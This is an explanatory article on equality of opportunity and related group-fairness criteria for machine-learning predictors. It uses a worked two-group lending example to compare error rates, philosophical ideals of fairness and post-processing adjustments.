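# Equality of opportunity as a fairness criterion for predictors

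## Predictors, error rates and the main group fairness criteria

In machine learning, equality of opportunity is a test of whether a rule that makes predictions about people treats groups fairly. It requires that people who merit a favourable decision, such as borrowers who would repay a loan, have the same chance of getting it whichever group they belong to. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) with credit, employment, education and criminal justice in mind, where anti-discrimination law applies and institutions increasingly act on predictions.

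Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, counted more than twenty definitions of fairness from the preceding few years. The four most widely used are demographic parity, equalized odds, equality of opportunity and predictive parity, according to the review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026). Researchers in educational testing developed criteria similar to some of these in the 1960s and 1970s, when they asked whether college entrance tests predicted grades equally well for Black and white students. Computer scientists rediscovered that work decades later, as the textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), describes.

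Each of the four compares some rate between groups, and most of the confusion in the subject comes from mixing up the rates.

### Target, score and threshold

A predictor is a rule that turns what a decision-maker knows about a person into a yes-or-no prediction or a score. The outcome it predicts is the target, written Y. For a lender, Y = 1 if the applicant would repay and Y = 0 if the applicant would default. The lender must decide before it can observe Y, so it uses a prediction, written Ŷ, based on information such as income and credit history.

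Somebody has to choose the target, and the choice is rarely obvious. In the Federal Reserve data behind a well-known study of credit scores, described in *Classification*, a person counts as a failure if, during the period, they fell 90 days behind on any account or acquired a public-record item or a new collection-agency account. A borrower who paid late but in full can therefore count as a failure.

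Most predictors produce a score, which in the simplest case estimates the probability that Y = 1. A threshold then turns the score into a decision, so a lender approves everyone above the cut-off and refuses everyone below it. If both kinds of mistake lose the lender the same amount, it should use the most accurate threshold, which is one half. In lending the losses differ, because a default can lose the principal while refusing someone who would have repaid loses only the interest. Barocas and his co-authors give an illustration in which a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. The lender then breaks even on an applicant whose chance of repaying is six in seven, so it should set its threshold at about 86%. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) formally separates the prediction from the decision, since a lender could in principle apply any rule to a score.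 In the example that follows, approving an applicant is the same as predicting that the applicant will repay.

A group is a set of people who share a value of a protected attribute A, such as race or sex. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom Y = 1.

### The loan example

Suppose a lender evaluates two hypothetical groups of 1,000 applicants each. In Group 1, 600 applicants would repay, and the lender approves 480 of them along with 80 of the 400 who would default. In Group 2, 300 would repay, and the lender approves 180 of them along with 70 of the 700 who would default.

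| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, approved | 480 | 80 | 560 |
| Group 1, refused | 120 | 320 | 440 |
| Group 2, approved | 180 | 70 | 250 |
| Group 2, refused | 120 | 630 | 750 |

A confusion matrix is a table that sorts the people in a group into four cells by their predicted and actual outcomes. When a lender predicts who will repay a loan, a true positive is an applicant who gets the loan and would repay it, and a false positive is one who gets the loan but would default. A false negative is an applicant who is refused but would have repaid, and a true negative is one who is refused and would have defaulted. Each group has its own matrix.

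The example stipulates how many refused applicants would have repaid. Real lenders can't observe this, a problem known as selective labels. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2021) discusses it among the field's hidden assumptions.

Every rate in the subject comes from dividing some of these cells by others.

| Measure | Calculation | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | would repay ÷ all applicants | 60% | 30% |
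| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all applicants | 80% | 81% |
| Approval rate | approved ÷ all applicants | 56% | 25% |
| True positive rate | approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 20% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | approved repayers ÷ all approved | 86% | 72% |

The predictor refuses two in five Group 2 applicants who would repay, compared with one in five in Group 1, so a Group 2 applicant who would repay has reason to object. It wrongly refuses 120 applicants in each group, but Group 2 has half as many applicants who would repay. A lender that reported only accuracy would leave out this difference, and could say that its predictor works equally well for both groups, or even slightly better for Group 2.

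Accuracy does not reflect this because it gives a correct refusal the same weight as a correct approval, and Group 2 contains many defaulters. Refusals make up 630 of the 810 correct decisions in Group 2, compared with 320 of the 800 in Group 1. A lender that refused every applicant in Group 2 would still be 70% accurate there.

Groups with similar accuracy can also have different error rates in real data. Verma and Rubin trained a standard statistical model on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. Accuracy was 68% for the men and 71% for the women, a gap they considered minor. The true positive rate was 86% for both groups, but the false positive rate was 70% for the men and 55% for the women, so men with bad credit were more likely than women with bad credit to be rated good. Identifying which error rate differs requires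 computing both.

The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people whose target is negative, here everyone who would default. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* mistakenly divides by everyone predicted positive, which gives the false discovery rate. This error reverses the comparison between the groups. The false positive rate is 20% for Group 1 and 10% for Group 2, while the false discovery rate is 14% for Group 1 and 28% for Group 2.

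The word "positive" can also mislead, because it doesn't mean that the outcome is good. In lending, the positive outcome is usually repayment, so a false negative denies a loan to an applicant who would have repaid it. Tools that predict crime for the courts label rearrest as positive, so the error that harms the person is a false positive, which can put someone in jail who would not have committed an offence. Credit models that predict default instead of repayment also label the bad outcome as positive.

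### Three families of criteria

Almost every group fairness criterion falls into one of three families, which Mitchell and colleagues distinguish by whom the criterion compares across groups: everyone, people with the same true outcome, or people who received the same decision.

**Equal decisions.** Demographic parity holds nothing fixed. It requires the same share of favourable decisions in every group:

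P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2)

The expression to the right of the bar specifies which people to count, and the expression to the left specifies what share of them to measure. The loan example clearly fails the criterion, with rates of 56% and 25%. People sometimes choose this criterion because it ignores who would repay. Mitchell and colleagues explain that a person may think the favourable decision is good for anyone who gets it, the recorded outcomes are too badly measured to rely on, or the difference in base rates is itself the product of injustice.

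**Equal error rates.** Here the comparison runs between people with the same outcome. Equality of opportunity looks only at those whose target is positive, and requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 2)

Equalized odds adds the matching condition for Y = 0, so false positive rates must also be equal. The loan example fails both conditions. Applicants from Group 1 are more likely to get the loan, both among those who would repay (80% against 60%) and among those who would default (20% against 10%).

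**Equal meaning of a prediction.** The remaining family compares people who received the same prediction, and looks at how they turned out. Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 2)

In the example, 72% of approved applicants in Group 2 repay their loans, compared with 86% in Group 1. Someone who looked only at these figures might conclude that the lender was too generous to Group 2, but the true positive rates suggest the opposite. This conflict is general, and much of the literature since 2016 has addressed it.

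When the predictor gives a score, the corresponding requirement is calibration within groups. In every group, of the people who receive a score of s, a share s must turn out positive:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and group a

Calibration differs from predictive parity, as the loan example shows. Suppose the lender's approved applicants had only two scores, 0.9 and 0.6, both above its threshold. In Group 1, 480 approved applicants scored 0.9 and 80 scored 0.6. In Group 2, 100 scored 0.9 and 150 scored 0.6. Suppose also that the scores are perfectly calibrated, so that 90% of those who scored 0.9 and 60% of those who scored 0.6 repay. Group 1 then has 432 + 48 = 480 repaid loans out of 560, and Group 2 has 90 + 90 = 180 out of 250, as in the table. Applicants with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups, but the overall repayment rate among approved applicants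 is 86% in Group 1 and 72% in Group 2, because a larger share of Group 2's approved applicants had the lower score.

These families also differ in whose position they reflect. Mitchell and colleagues associate equal error rates with the people whom the predictor judges. A creditworthy applicant, for example, wants to know how creditworthy applicants fare. Equal meaning suits the decision-maker, who sees a prediction and wants to know how reliable it is. Defenders of equal meaning argue that it is natural to group people by their predictions, because the prediction is all anyone has at the moment of decision. That describes the lender's position fairly, but it is less obvious why a refused applicant should accept equal meaning as the test of fairness.

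### One criterion, several names

Some criteria have more than one name because the field grew quickly and across several disciplines. Verma and Rubin, Mitchell and colleagues, and the dictionary of criteria at the end of *Classification* record the following aliases, among others.

| Family | Criterion | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Equal decisions | Demographic parity | Independence, statistical parity, group fairness, equal acceptance rate |
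| Equal error rates | Equalized odds | Separation, error rate balance, conditional procedure accuracy |
| Equal error rates | Equality of opportunity | Equal opportunity, false negative error rate balance |
| Equal error rates | Equal false positive rates only | Predictive equality, false positive error rate balance |
| Equal meaning | Predictive parity | Equal positive predictive value, outcome test |
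| Equal meaning | Equal predictive values for approvals and refusals | Sufficiency, conditional use accuracy equality |
| Equal meaning | Calibration within groups | Well-calibration |

Some of these names are easy to confuse. Predictive parity and predictive equality belong to different families, and a predictor can satisfy one while failing the other. "Group fairness" sometimes means demographic parity and sometimes the whole collection. Authors also group related criteria together. For example, *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) puts sufficiency, predictive parity and calibration within groups under a single heading, though the calculation above shows that a calibrated score can produce approvals that fail predictive parity. The safest way to tell which criterion a paper or audit means is to check the denominator of the rate it compares.

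### Why ignoring the protected attribute fails

A simpler proposal for preventing discrimination by race or sex is to remove those attributes from the predictor's data. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness. Hardt and colleagues dismiss it as ineffective because of what they call redundant encodings, meaning other features from which the protected attribute can be worked out.

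A single feature usually reveals little about group membership. *Classification* gives the example of visiting the website Pinterest, which in the United States had a slight statistical association with being female, far too slight to identify anyone's sex. But a browsing history contains many such clues, and together they allow a fairly accurate guess. If a model would use the attribute when given it, a model trained without it can recover much the same information from the clues and make essentially the same decisions. This can happen without any programmer intending it, because training favors whatever improves accuracy, and group membership improves accuracy whenever base rates differ. The lender in the loan example need not have known who belonged to which group; the counts could have come from a rule that did not have the attribute as an input.

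Switching a person's recorded gender cannot show whether other features stand in for gender if the model never receives gender as an input. Verma and Rubin tried this test on their German credit model. When the model used applicants' gender, switching it changed the prediction in 8.8% of cases. After they retrained the model without gender, switching it changed no predictions, and they took this as a sign that no other feature was standing in for gender. But the result would have been the same however many stand-ins the remaining features contained.

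Blindness can also go wrong when the remaining features encode the group too poorly. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 personal loans from an American online lending platform whose model excluded race and gender. Loans to women earned the lender 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, while those to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers built a blind model from the same features. They traced the gaps to miscalibration, with blind underwriting overestimating the risk of lending to women and underestimating the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Women were less risky to lend to than men with the same score, so they paid more interest than their risk warranted. The researchers found that adding race and gender to the model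 would correct the error, but doing so would break fair lending law.

Even checking for such gaps requires knowing each person's group. The platform could not legally ask, so it estimated race from people's surnames and where they lived, and gender from their first names.

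## What equality of opportunity requires

Equality of opportunity and the stronger criterion, equalized odds, both compare people whose true outcomes are the same. Hardt and colleagues define equalized odds first. A predictor satisfies it if the prediction is independent of group membership given the target:

Ŷ ⊥ A | Y

Among applicants who would repay, knowing someone's group then gives no further information about whether the lender approves them, and the same holds among applicants who would default. When the target and the prediction are both yes-or-no, the condition amounts to two equations:

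P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 2), for y = 1 and y = 0

The equation requires equal true positive rates for y = 1 and equal false positive rates for y = 0. The independence form also covers targets with many possible values, such as the amount a borrower will repay.

Equality of opportunity keeps only the equation for y = 1. Hardt and colleagues reason that Y = 1 is often the "advantaged" outcome, such as not defaulting on a loan, and that people who would repay should have an equal opportunity to get one. Without the condition on defaulters, the lender has more freedom, so meeting this weaker criterion usually costs less.

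In the loan example, the true positive rates are 80% and 60%. The lender could close the gap by approving 60 more Group 2 applicants who would repay, by refusing 120 of the Group 1 repayers it now approves, or by making a smaller change in each group. These options all satisfy equality of opportunity equally well. Equalized odds would also require the lender to match the false positive rates, now 20% and 10%. If the lender raised both of Group 2's rates to Group 1's levels, it would approve 240 repayers and 140 defaulters in Group 2, or 38% of the group, compared with 56% of Group 1. Approval rates can still differ under equalized odds because the groups' base rates differ.

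A predictor can satisfy both criteria without predicting well. For example, a lender would satisfy both by approving everyone, refusing everyone, or drawing lots.

Equalized odds and equality of opportunity are both oblivious, meaning they depend only on the joint statistics of prediction, target and group. An auditor can check them without seeing anyone's income or credit history, or the formula that produced the score. Hardt and colleagues point out that companies often keep the formula and the training data secret, so no other kind of test may be possible. An earlier proposal by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues required a predictor to treat similar people similarly, but a measure of how similar two applicants are is hard to devise. Equalized odds uses the recorded outcome instead of such a measure.

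### From decisions to scores

A score S satisfies equalized odds if S is independent of A given Y. This means that repayers' scores have the same distribution in both groups, and so do defaulters' scores. Applying a single threshold to such a score produces a predictor that also satisfies equalized odds. For a score to satisfy equality of opportunity, only the repayers' scores must have the same distribution in both groups.

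Equality at every threshold is much more demanding than equality at one. Suppose that half of the repayers in Group 1 score 0.9, 30% score 0.7 and 20% score 0.4, while in Group 2 the shares are 20%, 60% and 20%. A lender with a threshold of 0.6 approves 80% of repayers in each group and satisfies equality of opportunity. If it raises the threshold to 0.8 during a recession, it approves 50% of repayers in Group 1 and 20% in Group 2. An audit at the old threshold would not have revealed this gap.

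### The case against demographic parity

Hardt and colleagues offered their criteria as an alternative to demographic parity, against which they raise two objections, both following Dwork and colleagues.

First, equal approval rates do not ensure fair treatment. A lender can match the percentages while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. This can happen without ill will if the lender has little data on one group. Suppose the lender in the loan example still approves 560 applicants from Group 1, 480 of whom would repay, but approves 560 from Group 2 at random. On average, 168 of those 560 would repay. The lender now satisfies demographic parity, but it approves fewer of Group 2's repayers than the 180 it approved before.

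Their other objection is that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. A lender that knew exactly who would repay would approve 60% of Group 1 and 30% of Group 2. To approve 45% of each group, it would have to refuse 150 people who would repay and approve 150 who would default. Hardt and colleagues think a perfect predictor can hardly count as discriminatory, because it matches what happens. Equalized odds and equality of opportunity always permit a perfect predictor, since its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group.

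The second objection is only as strong as the case for using the recorded outcome as the standard. Someone who prefers demographic parity because they consider the difference in base rates unjust will not accept reproducing that difference as evidence that a predictor is fair.

The first objection also partly applies to equality of opportunity. If the lender approved 80% of Group 2 at random, it would approve 240 repayers and 560 defaulters on average. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 80%, even though the lender had not tried to distinguish between applicants in Group 2. Equalized odds would rule this out, because the false positive rate would be 20% in Group 1 and 80% in Group 2. Hardt and colleagues accept that their weaker criterion can make it easier for defaulters in a poorly predicted group to get loans. They defend this on the basis of who bears the losses from mistakes.

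### Who pays for uncertainty

A lender that maximizes profit without any constraint may not find it worthwhile to learn how to predict repayment in a small group. It then refuses creditworthy people in that group because it can't identify them. Hardt and colleagues argue that equality of opportunity shifts the burden of poor prediction from these applicants to the lender. If the lender must approve the same share of repayers in every group, predicting poorly means approving more defaulters. Unlike the applicants, the lender can improve its predictions by collecting better data or finding features that predict repayment more directly.

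Suppose the lender's data do not distinguish at all among the 750 Group 2 applicants it refuses. To approve 60 more repayers, it would have to approve half of those 750 at random, which would add 315 defaulters. If a default costs six times what a good loan earns, those defaults would cancel the earnings of 1,890 good loans. With better data, the lender would approve fewer defaulters along with the 60 repayers, and with a perfect predictor it would approve none.

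Equalized odds gives the lender a stronger incentive to predict accurately for every group, because the lender must predict as poorly for everyone as it does for the group that is hardest to predict. The lender therefore can't treat a small group's errors as a small expense.

However, the lender in this example could equalize the true positive rates more cheaply by refusing 120 of the Group 1 repayers it now approves. Both rates would then be 60%, and the lender would lose the earnings of at most 120 good loans. Creditworthy people in Group 1 would bear part of the burden of uncertainty, and nobody in Group 2 would gain. Hardt and colleagues noticed a milder version of this when they studied American credit scores: equalized odds made it slightly harder for non-defaulters in all groups to get loans.

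Better data may also fail to close the gap. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes a case in which most defaults follow unexpected job losses and one group holds less secure jobs. If nobody can predict the layoffs when the lender decides, no investment in data will equalize the error rates. The chapter suggests that an institution should perhaps stop using predictions for a decision when base rates differ so much that large gaps would remain. The incentive argument is therefore strongest where a lender predicts poorly because it has not tried to do better.

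### Which outcome merits the favourable decision

Equality of opportunity compares true positive rates only when a positive target means that the person merits the favourable decision. If the lender recorded default as the positive target, the people who merit a loan would have negative targets, and the relevant error would be a false positive, in which the predictor labels a repayer a defaulter.

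| Measure when the target is default | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (defaulters labelled as defaulters) | 80% | 90% |
| False positive rate (repayers labelled as defaulters) | 20% | 40% |

The lender's decisions have not changed. An analyst who mechanically compared true positive rates would now measure how well the lender catches defaulters and miss the repayers' complaint, which appears in the second row.

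In crime prediction, where the positive target is reoffending, the people who merit release are those who would not reoffend, so equality of opportunity requires equal false positive rates among them:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 2)

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica made this comparison for COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness* (Kong, 2025) recounts the finding that the tool falsely labelled Black defendants as future criminals about twice as often as white defendants. *Relative notions of fairness* gives a reason for concentrating on this error. Wrongful detention harms the person detained, whereas releasing people who reoffend endangers the public. The danger to the public depends mainly on how many future reoffenders the courts release, and much less on how those errors are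 divided between groups.

A bad outcome can also merit a favourable decision. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, imagine a city that predicts which children will leave school early and gives their families cash assistance. Leaving school early is both the positive target and what merits the money, so the true positive rate is the right rate to compare. The same is true of a lung cancer test that determines who gets treatment.

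Sometimes neither decision is favourable to everyone. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an invasive examination that benefits patients who have the suspected disease and harms those who don't. Sick patients should have the same chance of getting the examination whatever their group, and healthy patients the same chance of avoiding it, which is the criterion called equalized odds. Because equalized odds covers both kinds of error, the result is the same whichever outcome an analyst calls positive.

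### The moral ideals of the same name

Hardt and colleagues cite no political philosophers, though they do cite a White House report that called for "equal opportunity by design". Later writers connected their criterion to political philosophy, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still presents the comparison of true positive rates as a translation of the philosophical ideal. But philosophers use "equality of opportunity" for several ideals, which differ on how much of a person's situation an institution should take as given.

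**Formal equality of opportunity**, also called "careers open to talents", requires institutions to open positions to everyone and to judge applicants only on relevant qualifications. Researchers in machine learning often equate it with removing protected attributes from the data. Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, argue that it also requires a test to measure qualifications equally well in every group. In their example, the SAT, an American college entrance test, overstates the potential of students who can afford a lot of preparation and understates the potential of those who can't. A college that selected on these scores would violate formal equality of opportunity even if it knew nothing about its applicants' backgrounds.

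The philosopher Bernard Williams showed how little formal equality of opportunity can achieve. In his imaginary society any child may compete to become a warrior, but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. The true positive rate also leaves out unequal chances to become qualified. Suppose half of the warriors' children become able fighters but only one in fifty of the other children do, and the trials select nine in ten able fighters from each background. The trials satisfy equality of opportunity as Hardt and colleagues define it, because the true positive rate is the same for both groups.

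**Fair equality of opportunity**, the version John Rawls defended, requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. It applies long before anyone submits an application. For example, a society that satisfied it would fund schools so that talented children from poor families had the same prospects as equally talented children from rich ones.

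**Luck egalitarianism** goes further and holds that unchosen circumstances should not affect how people fare at all. But circumstances also affect how hard people try, so the economist John Roemer compares each person with others in the same circumstances and treats two people as having made equal efforts if they rank equally within their own groups.

Heidari and colleagues illustrate the difference between Rawls and Roemer with four job applicants, treating years of education as effort and gender as circumstance. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. On Rawls's view, Alice and Bob should have the same prospects. On Roemer's view, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, because each ranks first within their own gender, and an employer may prefer Alice to Bob. Khan and colleagues object that Roemer's method gives no way to choose between the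 best applicants from different groups for a single position.

### From the ideals to error rates

Heidari and colleagues connect these ideals to the statistical criteria by defining a person's advantage as the benefit the person gets minus the benefit the person deserves. In their version of Rawls's principle, among people who deserve the same benefit, advantage must have the same distribution in every group.

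Equalized odds follows from assuming that the benefit an applicant gets is the decision (Ŷ) and the benefit the applicant deserves is the target (Y). Someone who would repay then has an advantage (Ŷ − Y) of 0 if the lender approves them and −1 if it refuses them. Someone who would default has an advantage of 1 if approved and 0 if refused. For repayers in both groups to have the same distribution of advantage, the lender must refuse the same share of them in each group, which means equal true positive rates. The same reasoning for defaulters gives equal false positive rates.

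The derivation therefore leads to equalized odds. Equality of opportunity, though named after the philosophers' concept, requires only the half of equalized odds that concerns people who would repay. It allows groups to differ in how often their members get loans that, on this account, they do not deserve.

Changing what people deserve, or what counts as a benefit, produces other criteria.

| Criterion | What a person deserves | What a person gets | Ideal |
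|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same as everyone else | The decision | Rawls |
| Equal accuracy | The same as everyone else | The predictor's error, helpful or harmful | Rawls |
| Equalized odds | The true outcome | The decision | Rawls |
| Equal predictive values | The prediction | The true outcome | Roemer |

The last row looks odd because it makes a prediction the measure of what someone deserves. Heidari and colleagues defend it with the example of drunk driving, which the law punishes according to the risk the driver took, whether or not they caused an accident.

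The moral argument depends entirely on the assumptions in the column about what people deserve. Heidari and colleagues state that equalized odds assumes everyone with the same true outcome is equally deserving. They warn that outcomes do not always reflect what people are responsible for, and that past injustice may have shaped them. In lending, the assumption is hard to reconcile with Rawls. Two equally careful borrowers can lose their jobs in the same month, and the one whose parents can cover the payments will repay. The target then reflects a difference in family wealth, which Rawls wanted to keep from affecting people's prospects.

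For this reason Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, is right that Rawls's principle and the statistical criterion differ. He thinks Rawls's principle is closer to demographic parity, or to a version of it that first allows for relevant differences, because groups with equal talent and truly equal opportunities should succeed at equal rates. He also limits the principle to access to positions in society, mainly through education and hiring. For loans he applies another of Rawls's principles, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Since loans that people can't repay do the most damage, he would start with false positives, which equality of opportunity does not constrain.

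In *Relative notions of fairness*, Barocas and his co-authors connect error rates to a different ideal, a "middle" view on which decision-makers should discount differences caused by past injustice. A group that suffers more wrongful refusals may fall further behind, so unequal error rates can be a sign that decisions are perpetuating disadvantage. They admit that the connection is loose and that equal error rates are the hardest of the main criteria to tie to any moral principle. One reason is that the criterion doesn't discount any differences, so an applicant who would default because of inherited poverty still counts as a defaulter.

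### Fair equality of chances

Loi and colleagues later proposed a principle that does not depend on any particular theory of what people deserve. They call whatever justifies unequal outcomes the justifier, J, which could be need, effort or contribution. U is the benefit or harm that a person receives. Their principle, fair equality of chances, requires that equally deserving people have the same expected benefit in every socially salient group, meaning a group such as a race or sex that shapes how people interact across much of social life:

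E(U | J = j, A = 1) = E(U | J = j, A = 2), for every j

The restriction to socially salient groups matters because every imperfect procedure treats some equally deserving people differently. If a court happened to acquit innocent people born on odd dates more often than those born on even dates, the convictions would be unjust to the innocent people convicted, but Loi and colleagues would not call the procedure unfair for that reason. If the court convicted 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men, they would call it unfair, even if something other than race explained the difference. They present the principle as necessary but not sufficient for fairness. A lottery would satisfy it while giving many people what they do not deserve.

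The principle becomes equalized odds under two conditions. The true outcome must be what justifies unequal treatment (J = Y), and the decision must be what benefits or harms people (U = Ŷ, where the decision follows the prediction). The school example meets both conditions by stipulation, since leaving school early is the only thing in it that justifies assistance and the money is worth the same to every family. Loi and colleagues concede that real data may never contain an outcome that qualifies, because the records may be biased or contain nothing that corresponds to what matters morally.

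The choice of target is therefore a moral choice even when the records are accurate. *Relative notions of fairness* describes an employer that wants to hire applicants who will accept a particularly low salary. If Y = 1 means accepting that salary, the employer satisfies equality of opportunity as long as applicants who would accept it have the same chance of being hired in every group. Few people would say that accepting a low salary makes someone merit the job. Predicting who will stay longest is less obviously a problem, but it disfavours people who plan to start a family, including those who prepared for the job as well as anyone else.

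Lenders have a better case for using repayment as the test of who merits a loan. Khan and colleagues point out that a bank has to lend to people who will repay, and can't survive by lending to people who would have repaid had their lives gone differently. The test is therefore reasonable from the bank's point of view, but it doesn't show that the applicants had a fair chance to become creditworthy.

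### Before and after the decision

In the loan example, 60% of Group 1 and 30% of Group 2 would repay. Equality of opportunity takes these figures as given, even if they result from earlier discrimination. In an example from Khan and colleagues, women at an investment bank get smaller portfolios and slower promotions than men, so they have weaker records when a senior position opens. A selection process that finds the best-qualified women as reliably as the best-qualified men will still appoint fewer women. The men it appoints then gain more experience, which widens the gap before the next competition. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering", because the original discrimination reappears as a difference in qualifications.

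Khan and colleagues observe that by the time a predictor makes a decision, it is too late to give people the opportunities they missed. An institution can still treat the decision as an opportunity for the future. They suggest that a law firm could set the minimum qualifications for a paralegal, draw lots among the applicants who meet them and train the people it hires. Error rates would not reflect such a firm's goal.

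The "same chance" in equality of opportunity is an average over the qualified people in a group. Most predictors are deterministic, so if a lender has a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, the chance of approval given the lender's data is 100% for four in five repayers and 0% for the rest. Loi and colleagues note that equal error rates are compatible with very unequal chances for individuals, as long as the inequalities balance out between groups.

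The criterion also covers only people who apply. Suppose the lender raises Group 2's true positive rate to 80%, so that it approves 240 of the 300 repayers, and then discourages a random half of Group 2 from applying. About 150 repayers still apply, and the lender approves about 120 of them. The rate is still 80%, so the lender satisfies equality of opportunity.

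## How a predictor is made to satisfy the criterion

A developer who wants a predictor to satisfy equality of opportunity can change the training data, add a constraint to the training, or adjust the decisions after training. Hardt and colleagues proposed the third approach. Their method leaves the trained predictor unchanged and builds a second one, called a derived predictor, that uses only the original output, the person's group and, where necessary, a random draw. A lender, for example, needs past data on predictions, groups and outcomes to work out the new rule, but only an applicant's original prediction and group to apply it.

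### Adjusting approvals and refusals

Suppose the lender in the loan example kept no scores, only its approvals and refusals. In each group, it can then change only the share of approvals it keeps and the share of refusals it reverses. It can't tell one approved applicant from another, so it must choose at random whose decision to change.

The method starts by plotting each group as a point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Group 1 is at (20%, 80%) and Group 2 is at (10%, 60%). Equality of opportunity requires only that the two points be at the same height, while equalized odds requires them to coincide.

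The next step is to draw the region that each group can reach. Four rules mark its corners. Refusing everyone puts a group at (0%, 0%), and approving everyone puts it at (100%, 100%). Keeping every decision leaves the group where it is, and reversing every decision moves Group 1 to (80%, 20%) and Group 2 to (90%, 40%). By mixing these rules at random, the lender can move a group to any point in the four-sided figure with these corners, and Hardt and colleagues prove that it can reach no others. For example, if the lender withdraws a random half of Group 1's approvals, Group 1 moves to (10%, 40%), halfway to (0%, 0%).

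To satisfy equalized odds, the lender must choose a point that lies inside both figures. It wants a high true positive rate (T) and a low false positive rate (F), so only the upper-left edge of the overlap matters. Group 1's figure limits the first part of that edge and Group 2's figure limits the rest:

T = 4F (from refusing everyone towards Group 1's original point)

T = 0.6 + 4/9 × (F − 0.1) (from Group 2's original point towards approving everyone)

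These lines cross where F is 15.6% and T is 62.5%.

The last step is to find the point with the lowest loss, which is the number of errors if both kinds count equally. The two groups together contain 900 repayers and 1,100 defaulters, so a rule with the same T and F in both groups makes 900 × (1 − T) + 1,100 × F errors. Both the loss and the limits are linear in the shares that the lender can choose, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. At least one corner is always a best solution, so it is enough to compare the corners. Refusing everyone gives 900 errors, approving everyone gives 1,100, and the crossing point gives about 509.

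The lender reaches the crossing point by withdrawing about 22% of Group 1's approvals and reversing 6.25% of Group 2's refusals. The table compares the result with the original decisions and with the best adjustment for equality of opportunity alone. The fractions are averages over the lottery.

| | Original | Equalized odds | Equality of opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 repayers approved | 480 | 375 | 360 |
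| Group 1 defaulters approved | 80 | 62.5 | 60 |
| Group 2 repayers approved | 180 | 187.5 | 180 |
| Group 2 defaulters approved | 70 | 109.4 | 70 |
| True positive rates (Group 1, Group 2) | 80%, 60% | 62.5%, 62.5% | 60%, 60% |
| False positive rates (Group 1, Group 2) | 20%, 10% | 15.6%, 15.6% | 15%, 10% |
| Total errors | 390 | 509 | 490 |

Equalized odds adds 119 errors. In Group 1, 105 people who would repay no longer get loans. In Group 2, between seven and eight more people who would repay get loans, along with about 39 who would default. Most of the new loans go to defaulters because the lender reverses refusals without distinguishing who would repay, and 84% of the people it refused in that group would default.

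Equality of opportunity alone leads to the lower-error solution mentioned earlier, in which the lender withdraws a quarter of Group 1's approvals and changes nothing in Group 2. Critics object to this as levelling down. Reversing half of Group 2's refusals instead would have raised that group's rate to 80%, but with 645 errors rather than 490.

The direction of the adjustment depends on the losses the lender enters. If refusing a repayer cost twice as much as approving a defaulter, the cheapest way to satisfy equality of opportunity would be to raise Group 2's rate to 80% and leave Group 1's unchanged. But a default usually costs a lender more than refusing a repayer. If a default costs six times what a good loan earns, the lender in the example only breaks even on the applicants it approves in Group 1 and loses money on those in Group 2, so the program would refuse everyone, which satisfies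 both criteria. The algorithm guarantees equal rates at the lowest loss, so whoever sets the losses largely decides which group's rate changes.

The same technique works for standards that don't involve error rates. Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida (2025), in *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, show that the problem remains a linear program if the groups must have equal average benefit, whatever measure of benefit the developer chooses. Equalizing one quantity can leave others as unequal as they were, as their simulation of two groups of borrowers shows. The groups differed only in that one asked for $50,000 more per loan, and the lender approved half of each. Adjusting a predictor for equalized odds lowered its accuracy from 83.3% to 79.5% and left a gap of $25,384 in average funding, slightly wider than before. Adjusting for equal funding closed the gap and lowered accuracy by less than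 one percentage point.

### Adjusting a score

Lenders usually have scores, which they can use to identify the weakest approvals. In the calibrated scores introduced earlier, 480 of the 560 approved applicants in Group 1 scored 0.9 and 80 scored 0.6. To lower Group 1's true positive rate to 60%, the lender can refuse everyone who scored 0.6 and 80 of those who scored 0.9. It would still approve 360 repayers, as before, but only 40 defaulters instead of 60. Total errors fall from 490 to 470. In this example, Group 1's false positive rate also falls to 10%, the same as Group 2's, so the adjustment satisfies equalized odds as well, with 39 fewer errors than the lottery among approvals and refusals.

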